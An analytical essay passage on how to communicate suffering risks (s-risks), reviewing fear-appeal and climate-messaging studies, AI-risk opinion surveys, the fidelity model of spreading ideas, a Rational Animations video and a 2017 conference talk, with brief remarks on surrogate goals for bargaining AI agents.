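The helpful documents often included stories in which an AI considers a harmful action and rejects it. Someone writing about s-risks could likewise describe how a well-designed AI would respond to a chance to extort a rival, though nobody knows whether this would help. Developers have far more control than writers, because they choose the training data. They can leave out especially harmful texts and add good examples, and in this experiment adding examples worked better than filtering.

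### What secrecy costs defenders

People who could prevent threats also need to know about them. *Research priorities for preventing threats* asks, for example, how to make it harder for victims to hand over resources, and whether anyone could check for extortion before a money transfer goes through. Banks, engineers and lawmakers might be able to help with such questions.

Some defences work only if potential threateners have heard of them. The United States publicly refuses to give in to terrorists' ransom demands, so it would lose credibility by paying. Yudkowsky has suggested a subtler policy for a game in which two people must agree on how to split $10 or both get nothing. If the other player insists on $6, Yudkowsky would agree slightly less than five times out of six. The other player would then get just under $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, which is less than they would get from an even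 split, but this deters only players who know about the policy.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes giving an AI an extra, otherwise meaningless goal as a decoy. Ideally, threateners would target the decoy, and carrying out their threats would do little real harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents built on language models, such as one that cares about preventing people from burning money. A threatener who has never heard of the decoy can't target it, so developers would have to disclose at least that part of the design.

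Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. While the basilisk ban lasted, people who came across the argument elsewhere could not read on LessWrong why its users rejected it. Even in 2014 Yudkowsky explained the flaws reluctantly, because he thought experts should not say why a dangerous idea fails in case someone repairs it. Such a rule would deprive frightened readers of the refutation. It would also prevent anyone from checking whether the experts had judged the danger correctly, which is a serious drawback in such a small field.

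Researchers don't have to publish everything to get this kind of criticism. They can debate causes, safeguards and priorities in the open and share the details of a workable threat only with people who need them to defend against it. But an author may misjudge which details are dangerous, and Bostrom observes that anyone with a good idea will be tempted to share it. It therefore makes sense to ask a knowledgeable colleague before publishing a new way to make threats effective. An article that only explains what s-risks are hardly needs this check.

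## How wording and emotion change the response

Two articles with the same facts about s-risks can affect readers very differently. A message can affect attention (how many people read it and pass it on), belief (what they think is true or important), distress (how badly it upsets them) and action (what they do afterwards). A message can have a large effect on some of these and little on others. For example, a lurid article might spread widely and frighten its readers but persuade almost none of them.

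The closest experiments concern health, climate change and AI risk in general. None used a text about s-risks, so applying their results here takes some guesswork.

### Frightening messages about health

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following a recommendation, such as getting vaccinated. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, a fear appeal moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, relative to a comparison group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

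Raising fear from moderate to high made no clear difference. Only 21 samples allowed a proper comparison, and the average difference was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). This fits the 2019 guidelines' advice to use graphic descriptions only where they are essential, although the interval includes modest effects in either direction.

Other features of the message seemed to matter more:

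| Feature of the message | Average effect (standard deviations) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Assures people that they can act or that acting will work | 0.43 | 92 |
| Gives no such assurance | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses that the threat is severe and that the reader is at risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses only that the threat is severe | 0.23 | 125 |

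A typical s-risk article has the weaker feature in each pair. It describes an extremely severe threat, but most of the victims would be future beings rather than the reader. The author can seldom promise that anything the reader does will work, and useful contributions usually take years. However, these figures mostly compare different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the gaps, and the confidence intervals for the last two rows overlap. The estimated effect on behaviour of messages that stressed only severity ranges from −0.08 to 0.42, so they may have had no effect.

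Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire on average. But *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute in which some critics argue that such messages work only in very rare cases.

There is also less evidence on how messages affect action than on how they affect belief. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated. It compared a tetanus flipchart with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people took the vaccine.

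### Why fear needs a feasible action

One widely used explanation is the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* summarises. According to this model, a frightened person tries either to control the danger by doing what the message recommends or to control the fear by resisting the message. People are more likely to try to control the danger if they believe they can do something about it.

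*Appeal to fear in health care* lists three ways people control their fear, which Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953: they stop paying attention, turn on the person who is frightening them, or avoid the subject by forgetting it or playing it down. A reader of an s-risk article might close the page, call the author a crank, or decide that machines will obviously never feel anything. The last reaction can look like ordinary philosophical disagreement, so it is hard to tell whether fear or argument produced it.

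Some experiments fit the theory very well. In one by Wong and Cappella, which Tannenbaum and colleagues included, a threatening message had no effect when it gave people little confidence that they could act (−0.01) and a large effect when it gave them a lot (0.81). But in a smaller experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, the message worked about equally well with this reassurance (0.52) and without it (0.59). The theory's strongest prediction is that frightening people without reassuring them backfires, and the full set of experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected did not support it.

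That result is only partly reassuring for s-risk writers. A fear appeal by definition recommends an action, such as quitting smoking, so even the messages without reassurance included a recommendation. An article that only describes astronomical suffering does not. Its readers have to come up with their own remedy, and one claim in the extinction inference is that there is no better way to prevent the suffering. Naming a workable precaution therefore helps counter both helplessness and that inference.

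It is hard to find an action that the author can honestly recommend, because many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks backfire. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests setting a specific goal and then choosing an audience that can act on it. According to the guide, "Inform people about AI risk" is too vague a goal, but an author who wants some readers to choose a relevant career knows whom to address and what to ask for. A mathematician can apply for a course on conflict between AI systems, but it is much less clear what a retired bus driver should do. An author has little reason to frighten people without being able to suggest something they can do.

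### A climate study with four outcomes

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly that one message can improve one outcome and worsen another. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises about climate change or to a control group that read a literary passage. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page.

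One exercise tried to arouse negative emotions with "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. It raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise, but it reduced the number of trees people planted. Among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change, it also reduced support for climate policies.

This last result is probably the most relevant to s-risks. The average participant already believed strongly in climate change, scoring about 86 out of 100, whereas most people who come across s-risks will be unfamiliar with the idea or doubt it. The gloomy messages made even sceptics more willing to share. If s-risk messages worked the same way, a frightening article could make readers less willing to support precautions and still spread widely because those readers shared it.

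The tree result calls for more caution because the exercises that reduced planting were also the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some exercises still reduced planting, but five others appeared to increase it. The researchers suggest that people who had just read about an overwhelming problem may have thought planting a few trees was pointless. A reader who has just learned about suffering on a cosmic scale could feel the same about a small donation.

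In a gentler exercise, participants wrote a letter to a child close to them, to be read in the future, about what they were doing against climate change. This raised support for climate policies by 2.6%, the largest gain of any exercise, and worked for almost everyone, whatever they had believed beforehand. It too reduced tree planting. Another exercise made climate change feel closer in place and time, which raised belief in it by 2.3%. S-risk writers would find that hard to copy honestly, because the events they describe are distant and uncertain.

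When researchers in a linked study asked academics and members of the public to forecast some of these results, the academics were better at predicting changes in belief and policy support, but neither group could predict what people would do. S-risk writers who feel sure how readers will react to a particular wording may therefore be wrong, and so may the people who advise them to avoid it.

### Tests of AI-risk messages

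Experiments on AI risk are newer and smaller. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked American adults for their views on AI before and after they read one of several packets of articles. Four described language models or recommendation systems, either in human terms ("how they think") or in mechanical ones ("the mechanisms behind them"). A fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, contained published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 815 responses, 97 of them from readers of the Doomsday packet.

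Describing AI in human terms had little or no immediate effect on people's views. The Doomsday packet had a substantial effect, and it also led people to describe AI in more human terms themselves. So the subject of the articles mattered more than this choice of words. The researchers used the Doomsday articles as published, without a calmer version for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the alarming facts from that of the alarming tone. They measured opinions immediately after people read the articles, but did not measure distress or action.

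Opinions shifted surprisingly far at one live event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of people at a Harvard book talk, who estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe if advanced AI were developed unimpeded. Their median estimate was 50% beforehand and 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation. Those who had known least about the subject tended to shift most. But the attendees had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

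Experts were harder to persuade. In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read short pieces on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. If the same is true of s-risks, a first article could change a newcomer's mind quite a lot but barely affect the AI researchers whom the Center on Long-Term Risk most wants to reach. Those researchers would probably respond better to a technical result, as they did to emergent misalignment.

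### How people weigh suffering against happiness

Wording also has to fit what people already value. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked 5,776 people in nine experiments to judge imaginary populations. Participants thought a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall, so they gave suffering somewhat more weight than happiness. They also thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones.

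Most people are therefore likely to agree that preventing terrible suffering matters a great deal. They are much less likely to accept the Asymmetry, the view that creating a happy life is at best neutral. A writer who argues for precautions against extreme suffering starts from common ground with readers. Arguing that future happiness can't make up for that suffering requires overcoming readers' intuition first, and may make them gloomier.

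Participants cared about average welfare as well as total welfare. They even preferred adding suffering people to a world that was already miserable, as long as the newcomers suffered less and so raised the average. Large numbers alone may therefore impress people less than s-risk writers expect. In Althaus and Gloor's example of 10^25 unhappy individuals among 10^35 happy ones, the unhappy hardly change the average. When encouraged to reflect, participants gave more weight to totals, which suggests that the argument from scale depends on readers taking time to think it through.

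Judging an imaginary population on a questionnaire is very different from deciding whether to care about digital minds. The results help predict which moral claims will sound natural, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone will act on those claims.

### Five ways to word one claim

A writer who wants to warn that AI systems might use suffering as a threat could do so in several ways. These examples are invented:

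| Approach | Wording |
|---|---|
| Vivid scenario | The machine made a million minds that could feel, and hurt them until its rival gave in. |
| Abstract definition | Conflict between AI systems could bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. |
| Practical prevention | Developers can build AI systems that settle disputes without threatening to hurt anyone. |
| Worst-case AI safety | Test first for the failures that would cause the most suffering, such as an AI that carries out cruel threats. |
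| Shared values | Whatever future we hope for, nobody should get their way by making others suffer. |

The vivid scenario would probably attract the most attention, judging by the climate study. It would also be the easiest to dismiss as science fiction, because it mentions sentient programs and warring machines before the reader has any reason to believe in either. Every added detail must also come true, so the scenario is less probable than the general claim it illustrates.

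Vivid details can also distract readers from the point. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a tool that uses AI to help people imagine how a policy might affect their own lives. The tool made the consequences concrete but sometimes left the institutions and policies behind them vague. In a study about science funding, 13% of the responses describing how the exercise failed came from people who had focused on a personal predicament and lost sight of the policy. Someone who reads about a million tormented minds may likewise forget that the article was about how AI systems bargain.

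The abstract definition is accurate, but "cosmically significant" means little to a newcomer, and the definition doesn't suggest what to do. It suits readers who have already decided to study the subject. The wording about practical prevention offers a remedy immediately, an approach supported by the health experiments, and doesn't ask readers to judge whether the future is worth having. But readers who have never heard of the problem may wonder why anyone needs the solution.

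Worst-case AI safety assumes an audience that already takes AI failures seriously, and it is rather technical for the general public. An engineer can accept the recommendation as a sensible order of priorities without deciding whether machines can feel, since an AI that carries out cruel threats is dangerous to people too. Almost everyone would agree with the sentence about shared values, but many would find it too obvious to learn anything from.

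Campaigners against existential risk are also accused of science fiction. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, expects people to dismiss its warnings as "crazy talk" at first. Its *Communication Strategy* therefore recommends pointing to surveys of experts and to famous AI scientists who share the concern. S-risk writers can only partly use this approach, because those scientists are warning about existential risk, and presenting them as authorities on astronomical suffering would be misleading.

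PauseAI also tells its supporters to stress that AI needn't be sentient to be dangerous. This helps them avoid an argument about machine consciousness, but many s-risk scenarios make that argument unavoidable. A speaker who moves from extinction to s-risks in one talk may therefore bring it back. Starting with scenarios whose victims are humans or animals, such as a permanent dictatorship, would postpone it.

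Factory farming can illustrate s-risks without science fiction. The industry causes enormous suffering that nobody wants for its own sake, and an incidental s-risk would work the same way. For people who already object to factory farming, this comparison is probably the quickest explanation.

Comparing s-risks to factory farming may alienate some readers. A reader who eats meat hears that they are taking part in a moral catastrophe, and may become defensive and reject the rest of the argument. *Best practices for risk communication* warns that comparing a risk that outrages people with one that doesn't can make the speaker seem flippant. The comparison can also mislead, since the suffering on today's farms falls well short of Baumann's threshold for an s-risk. A reader who fully accepts the comparison may conclude that the present is already worse than nothing, a pessimism that Vollmer and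 colleagues hoped not to spread. Speakers could limit these problems by using farming to explain how the suffering comes about and saying plainly that s-risks would be far larger.

### Whether "suffering risk" is a good name

The name "suffering risk" causes some confusion. "Existential" suggests the highest possible stakes even to someone who has never seen a definition, but "suffering" can refer to anything from a toothache to a famine, so a newcomer can't tell from the name that it means suffering on an astronomical scale. One person who complained about this online wanted to write about a possible future harm and had spent time trying to work out whether it was bad enough to count as an s-risk, instead of just describing it.

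An s-risk researcher replied that "catastrophic suffering risk" could be used for smaller cases. The questioner noticed that this would make matters worse, because "catastrophic suffering risk" sounds more serious than "s-risk". The researcher also used "s-risk" only for suffering great enough to make the value of the future negative, and agreed that extinction would then be preferable. This definition is stricter than Althaus and Gloor's, and it makes a step of the extinction inference part of the term's meaning. A reader who learns the term this way can hardly hear about s-risks without comparing them with extinction.

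A stronger name might attract more attention, but it would also sound more like science fiction. Writing "risks of suffering on an astronomical scale" at first mention solves most of the problem. For many audiences, a writer can leave out the term and describe the particular danger instead.

### Ajantaival's common-ground proposal

Ajantaival (2025) goes further in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Center for Reducing Suffering), proposing that people organise much of their practical work around goals that others already share. The essay starts from three difficulties: people associate s-risks with one narrow family of ethical views, they see the work as competing with other good causes, and the goal itself hardly motivates anyone.

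Ajantaival argues that people lack motivation to reduce s-risks because they prefer concrete goals that they can finish and whose results they can see. Reducing s-risks is abstract and endless, may have no visible result even if it succeeds, and can do harm if it goes wrong. Someone may sincerely endorse this goal and still be drawn to almost any other task. The essay appeals to readers' own experience and offers no measurements, but its account fits the health experiments, in which people responded better when they could do something once and expect it to work.

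The proposed solution is to pursue proxies, which are more manageable goals that tend to reduce s-risks indirectly. The first step is to look for risk factors, just as a poor diet is a risk factor for many diseases. Examples include sadism among powerful people, escalating conflict and indifference to nonhuman beings. Baumann argued in 2019 that such factors make each other worse. For example, polarisation can help a cruel leader gain power, and that leader can then block efforts to prevent disaster. Keeping all the factors fairly low may therefore protect people better than eliminating one, even if nobody knows which catastrophe is most likely.

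The next step is to turn each risk factor into something to build:

| Risk factor | Shared goal |
|---|---|
| Neglect of nonhuman beings or future generations | Moral concern that includes everyone it should |
| Incentives to ignore harm | Correcting those incentives |
| Cruel or vengeful tendencies among powerful people | Countering those tendencies |
| Fanaticism and escalating conflict | Steering away from both |
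| Suffering made worse by advanced technology | Cooperative norms for new technologies |

People who have never heard of s-risks can support all of these for their own reasons. Someone who wants humanity to survive has as much reason to prevent wars between AI systems as someone who fears what such wars would do to digital minds. Ajantaival also limits the common ground to "non-extinctionist" measures, which rules out the extinction inference from the start.

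Replacing "s-risk" with a broader goal such as cooperation makes the message less precise. Ajantaival grants that the term is useful in discussion and analysis because it makes clear what everyone is talking about, and warns against pursuing a proxy so hard that one loses sight of the real aim. For example, a campaign for better cooperation might get rival companies to share safety research. Almost anyone would consider that a gain, but it may do nothing about the particular threats that could lead to astronomical suffering. People who joined for the sake of cooperation would have no reason to notice that those threats remained.

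Precise wording also matters when goals conflict. Two allies may both favour "cooperative norms" but disagree over a treaty that makes survival more likely while leaving a cruel government permanently in power. To discuss that disagreement, they would need to distinguish s-risks from extinction, a distinction they could avoid while they used the vaguer phrase.

There is also an honesty problem, much like the one with the 2019 guidelines. A campaigner who believes in inclusive moral concern for its own sake can promote it without mentioning s-risks, but if reducing s-risks is the campaign's main purpose, supporters may feel used when they find out. The campaigner can easily prevent this by explaining the further aim on the organisation's website and answering questions about it frankly. Researchers can keep using the exact term among themselves, as Ajantaival does throughout the essay.

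### Distress among readers

These experiments measured distress less than any other outcome. The climate study recorded belief, policy support, sharing and tree planting, but not how participants felt a week later. Hou and colleagues asked the Doomsday readers about control, jobs and safety testing, but did not ask whether they slept badly.

In the 71 health-study samples where researchers asked people how afraid they felt, frightening messages raised fear by a full standard deviation on average, more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Most of that fear may fade quickly, and warnings about s-risks may be less frightening than warnings about cancer because they concern distant digital minds rather than the reader's own body. But readers of an s-risk article have no step comparable to quitting smoking that would make them feel safer.

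The remaining evidence is mainly opinions and single reports. *Best practices for risk communication* claims that emotional appeals without matching steps for people to take are likely to cause severe distress, but cites no study. PauseAI thinks dread stops people from acting, so it advises its supporters to offer hope, but it also urges them to show their own fear and anger. Roko's argument reportedly gave one person nightmares, but it involved a personal threat to readers, unlike most writing about s-risks.

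Researchers could test the five wordings directly without much difficulty. They could randomly assign each person one wording, then ask about belief, distress and willingness to act, both right after reading and a month later. They would need roughly 400 people per wording, or 2,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two wordings. The study could show which wording upsets the average reader least, but it would probably miss rare, severe reactions. If one reader in 1,000 reacted very badly, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of the 400 people given a particular wording would react that way.

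## How the channel changes what the audience takes away

Even a well-worded message changes as people pass it on. The channel, meaning the place and format in which the message reaches people, limits how much an author can explain and affects whether a confused listener can ask a question before repeating the idea.

### The fidelity model

Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, compared the problem to the children's game of telephone. Players whisper a message along a line, and the last one announces something very different from the original. If they wrote the message down, less would change, and if they forwarded it by email, hardly anything would. Vaughan was writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs conferences and supports local groups. The model has four tests of a channel's fidelity, which is how much of an idea's detail and qualification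 survives:

- Breadth: how many ideas can the speaker cover?
- Depth: how much nuance can the speaker add?
- Environment: are people in a setting where they are willing to change their minds?
- Feedback: can the speaker adapt the message over time to make it more accurate?

A heated political argument on Twitter fails all four. A long in-person conversation does well, because the speaker can go into detail and focus on whatever the other person has misunderstood.

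Vaughan's case against mass media relies mainly on one example, earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Its supporters had explained the idea in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis, which discussed complications such as whether someone else would do the job anyway. Their interviews led to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan doubted that cleverer framing could have prevented this.

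Publicity of this kind can also drive away future supporters. Vaughan drew on Owen Cotton-Barratt's model, which separates how much people know about an idea from how favourably they feel towards it. A crude news story may win a few supporters quickly but put off many more who would have liked the full version. Someone who first hears that "some philosophers think we'd be better off dead" may never open a careful article about s-risks.

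The Centre for Effective Altruism once treated mass media as a key part of its work, but it moved towards books, podcasts and in-person meetings. Its *Models of Community Building* puts the lesson less strictly, as a reason to think about keeping nuance on any platform. A footnote adds that changing how people feel about an idea is harder than making them aware of it, so the centre concentrates on informing people who are already sympathetic.

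Retelling matters so much for s-risks because people can pass on the warning about terrible suffering but drop the explanation that extinction is not the remedy, even if nobody is hostile or especially careless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person who passes the message on has a 95% chance of keeping the warning and a 70% chance of keeping the explanation. After three retellings, the warning survives 86% of the time and the explanation only 34%.

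The model rests on reasoning and a few headlines. Vaughan did not test whether readers of the philosophy paper understood earning to give better than readers of the news stories, or how many people would have read the paper without them. The original essay also did not distinguish harmless misunderstandings from dangerous ones. Vaughan acknowledged this in a later forum comment and described effective giving as a fairly safe idea to publicise. Someone who misunderstands earning to give may take the wrong job, while someone who misunderstands s-risks may decide that humanity should die out. Under the model, s-risk writers therefore have more reason for caution than the centre had.

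### Who speaks if careful people stay silent

*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong* is a reply by someone with more than six years of experience using social media for political change. The author agrees that books and long conversations should remain the main way to explain complex ideas, but thinks organisations are wrong to stay off social media. People will come across the ideas there anyway, and if those who understand them best say nothing, the versions people see will come from strangers who may have missed the point. The author compares this to meeting someone who has heard about you from a mutual friend and already knows an "almost you".

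The reply's author calls it an unpolished draft and offers experience rather than data. The defense is also narrower than it may seem, because the author is more sympathetic to avoiding mass media than to avoiding social media.

The case for filling an information vacuum applies to s-risks only to the extent that people are already discussing them. LessWrong left such a vacuum when it banned discussion of Roko's basilisk, and outsiders did the explaining instead. But most of the public has never heard of s-risks, so they have no inaccurate version to correct. A popular video would mostly introduce the subject to people who then needed it explained. A clear article that people can find by searching for the term fills the vacuum with much less risk, because its readers have already heard of the subject.

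News stories about whether AI can suffer usually concern the chatbots people use now, so a reader may conclude that the whole question is whether to be polite to a chatbot. S-risk writers worry about far larger numbers of future minds. These stories could still help s-risk writers, because a reader who has taken machine sentience seriously once will find an article about digital minds less strange.

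### An animated introduction for a general audience

In May 2024 the YouTube channel Rational Animations released "S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction". The channel had found the script through a contest for texts of up to 2,500 words on subjects that matter to longtermists. The contest offered $5,000, a professional animation and possibly a job. Allen Liu was the main author, and his co-author, who goes by the name Writer, gave feedback along with the rest of the channel's writing team. Outside reviewers also commented, including some who wrote works that the script cites. Liu and Writer published the script online with the video. The script probably got more checking than most popular science videos do.

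The narration is roughly 1,500 words, or about ten minutes at an ordinary speaking pace. It is fairly broad, covering the definition, several scenarios, four reasons to take them seriously, some possible remedies and two objections, but each point gets only a few sentences.

The narrator admits early on that all the examples are speculative and can sound like science fiction. But the narrator points out that H. G. Wells imagined nuclear war in a 1914 novel, decades before it became a real danger. This shows that an idea from fiction can turn out to be serious, but not that suffering risks will, because people tend to forget the many predictions that came to nothing. The narrator's better point is that each scenario is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens may not be small. Each gets at most a sentence, much as in Baumann's work, which inspired the scenarios. They range from galaxies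 under warring dictators to a sentient program that suffers by accident and can't tell anyone.

The narrator reports Baumann's view that the total odds of s-risks are significant, then argues that even a small risk deserves attention if people can do something about it. The narrator's example is that people wear seat belts even though their chance of dying in a car accident in the next year is about one in 10,000. The comparison is easy to remember, but it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Statisticians count car deaths every year and engineers can test seat belts, but nobody can do either for s-risks. The narrator gives no estimate of the probability of s-risks and doesn't mention that 80,000 Hours and others think the worst outcomes are much less likely than extinction.

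The treatment of extinction is more mixed. The title and first sentence prompt viewers to compare s-risks with extinction, and the narrator soon describes a fate that makes lives "worse than non-existence". Later, the narrator replies directly to the extinction inference, saying that the alternative to astronomical suffering doesn't have to be extinction. The narrator asks viewers to imagine a universe of happy galaxies with one galaxy full of people in agony. Freeing those people would be a tremendous good and wouldn't require destroying the other galaxies. The narrator adds that people can care about s-risks and still think the best futures are worth fighting for.

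This is a good answer, but many viewers may not hear it because it comes about three quarters of the way through. Based on conversations with creators, Abramovitch assumed in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025) that people watch about a third of an AI safety video on average. A viewer who stopped this video at that point would have heard the definition and the comparison with extinction, but not the happy galaxies. Those who keep watching then hear the lottery argument, including the remark that more tickets aren't worth buying if the average future is bad. The narrator does not say whether s-risk researchers think the average future is bad. According to the 2019 guidelines, most of them expect a very positive future.

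The script also leaves out artificial intelligence almost entirely. It includes sentient programs, but the narrator never says "artificial intelligence" or mentions alignment. One sentence about conflict refers to a war much larger than any in history and to beings who force others to act against their will. The suggested remedies are wider moral concern, less power for malevolent people, cures for painful diseases and stronger institutions for peace.

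Leaving out AI makes the video easier to follow and avoids drawing attention to the threats that worry specialists most. But a mathematician who might be well suited to research on bargaining between AI systems would finish the video without learning that such research exists. The narrator doesn't mention a course or a job either, so even an enthusiastic viewer has to work out the next step alone.

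### How people responded to the video

In the most relevant response on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked whether it followed that human extinction could be desirable as a way to avoid an s-risk, and gave the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as an example. Others replied that it would be better to work directly on preventing the worst futures, and that many ways of making extinction more likely would also make s-risks more likely.

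Another commenter answered that it "definitely does" follow if an s-risk seems likely enough, and linked to an essay whose title recommends killing everyone when in doubt. Liu and Writer had not recommended this. But the 2019 guidelines advised authors to think about what readers might conclude, and a reader could get from the cheerful animation to that essay in one click.

One forum user was surprised that the video didn't mention conflict between advanced AI systems, apparently a priority of one of the main s-risk organisations. Others discussed whether factory farming was already an s-risk. The person who raised this hoped that agreeing on it would rid the subject of its "sci-fi" reputation. One reply was that a century of factory farming can't exceed the suffering of wild animals over hundreds of millions of years. Another was that it is nothing compared with digital minds trapped in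 hell. The video had not made clear how much suffering counts as an s-risk, even on a forum where many people know the subject.

The forum's automatically generated summary of the video lost two qualifications in a single retelling, a small example of the telephone game. The summary opens with the claim that s-risks may be more important to focus on than existential risks. In the video, the narrator attributes that claim to Althaus and Gloor, and says elsewhere that the attention s-risks deserve depends on a person's ethics.

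The few replies on LessWrong were mostly jokes. One person suggested that posts like this should open with Woody Allen's line about mankind's choice between despair and total extinction.

These comments can show that a particular misunderstanding is possible, but not how common it is. The people who wrote them already used forums about effective altruism or AI, and most people who watch a video never write anything. The person who asked about extinction may have been testing the argument rather than feeling tempted by it.

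YouTube comments would come from a broader audience but have similar limits. When the video "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?" reached 1.2 million views on its first day, a forum user looked through the top comments and found them mostly critical. Some viewers complained that the video never answered the question in its title, and others doubted that AI threatened humanity. Viewers who learned something and agreed with it have less reason to write. A comment also can't show what the person believed before watching.

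### What a channel's other videos lead viewers to expect

Viewers also judge a video by the others on the same channel. Rational Animations had learned this from the response to an earlier video, an introduction to longtermism. One forum user thought that video was a clear improvement but worried about the rest of the channel, which then included videos about memes and building circuits in Minecraft. The user had watched several of these, couldn't tell whether they were "legitimate science or buzzfeed-level rigour", and advised the channel to consider whom its videos attract and whom they put off effective altruism altogether.

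The channel's creator replaced thumbnails that looked like clickbait, hid one of the Minecraft videos and removed effective altruism from the channel's description, so that a failure would do the movement less harm. The creator also felt that safety and engagement were more or less in conflict, because a YouTube channel has to avoid boring people. A careful video about s-risks may therefore reach viewers who came to be entertained.

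The longtermism video also shows how hard it is to correct a mistake after release. The narrator said Toby Ord had estimated the probability of human extinction at 16%. A forum user pointed out that Ord's estimate covered only this century, and the channel added a note below the video. The note was still wrong, because Ord had estimated the chance of any existential catastrophe, including an unrecoverable dystopia. The channel then corrected the note, but the narration stayed the same, and many viewers never read the text below a video. The mistake is particularly unfortunate for s-risks, because it leaves out terrible futures and mentions only extinction.

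The two videos also treat the size of the future very differently. In the longtermism video, the narrator describes trillions upon trillions of worthwhile lives among the stars and quotes Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space means 100 trillion fewer of them. In the s-risk video, the first reason for concern is that the same expansion could create vast numbers of beings who suffer. Someone who watches both gets a fairly balanced account, but YouTube viewers often watch only one video, and each of these gives a one-sided impression of what is at stake in space.

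### A conference talk and its readers

Max Daniel spoke to a much narrower audience in 2017, at an effective altruism conference in Boston, where he could assume that his listeners wanted to do as much good as possible. According to the notes that the Center on Long-Term Risk published, he opened with a story about a man called Matt, who has to persuade Greta, an uploaded human mind inside a small egg-shaped device, to run her owner's smart home. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

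Daniel then told his audience that the story came from the British television series *Black Mirror* and was "virtually certain" not to happen. The story let him quickly make two points: a program might be able to suffer, and Matt, who isn't a sadist, makes Greta suffer only to get her to obey. Daniel later explained that the story wasn't itself an s-risk, since only one mind suffers in it.

An opening like this works well in a room where everyone stays for the explanation. On a video platform, someone could easily cut out the first minute and post it as a prediction by s-risk researchers. The Rational Animations video has no scene this vivid, which makes it less memorable but also harder to misuse.

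Daniel also had time to answer an objection that the video's narrator never raises. The philosopher Pascal argued that hell would be so terrible that people should try to avoid it even if they thought it very unlikely to exist, and a listener could suspect s-risk researchers of reasoning the same way. Daniel replied that Pascal had relied on an arbitrary choice of ancient books, while the case for s-risks uses scientific theories and knowledge of the world, which could in principle show that the probability isn't negligible. He didn't estimate that probability, but his listeners at least learned that the severity of an outcome isn't enough by itself to justify attention, a point the seat belt comparison leaves open.

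Daniel also addressed the worry that s-risks are too weird to attract support. Ten years earlier, he said, people had ridiculed the danger from superintelligent AI or confused it with *The Terminator*, and by 2017 Bill Gates was recommending a book about it. Like the story about Wells, this example picks out one strange idea that succeeded, but one is enough to show that weirdness doesn't rule out support, which is all Daniel was arguing.

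Readers of the published notes asked about extinction too. One described a switch that would have killed all life on the early Earth and asked if Daniel would have pressed it. He said he would not. He thought the evolution of life had probably made the world worse by his values, but he also thought that someone who shares the world with people of many different values should cooperate with them, which usually means not doing anything very harmful to their goals. Another reader proposed that people should push for extinction if they can't expect to make the average future good. Daniel replied that people would never all agree on whether that was so, and that it would be a tragedy if some altruists worked for extinction while others worked against it.

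Readers of a long and careful text also raised the question, but there the author answered it himself, in several hundred words, where later readers could find his reply. His reply was slow, and he apologised that the comment about the switch had waited a long time for a moderator. Text can also be revised in a way that a recording can't. In June 2019, the center rewrote part of the talk's text to explain why some people might accept astronomical suffering in exchange for an otherwise flourishing future.

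An article such as the 80,000 Hours profile gives an author similar freedom. It can present a low estimate of the risk alongside the reasons for concern, and its readers are often already deciding what to work on. They can also reread a difficult paragraph, while viewers of a video seldom go back.

### Workshops and courses

Invitation-only workshops offer much more time per person. The Effective Altruism Foundation's May 2019 workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, "Preventing disvalue from AI", lasted two and a half days. The 21 researchers who attended rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and the logistics 4.5. On average, they thought attending was about four times as valuable as what they would have done otherwise. The foundation ran two more workshops that year, a two-day one for junior researchers in Berlin and a three-day one for a mixed group near London. It also shared nine internal articles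 and working papers with the participants.

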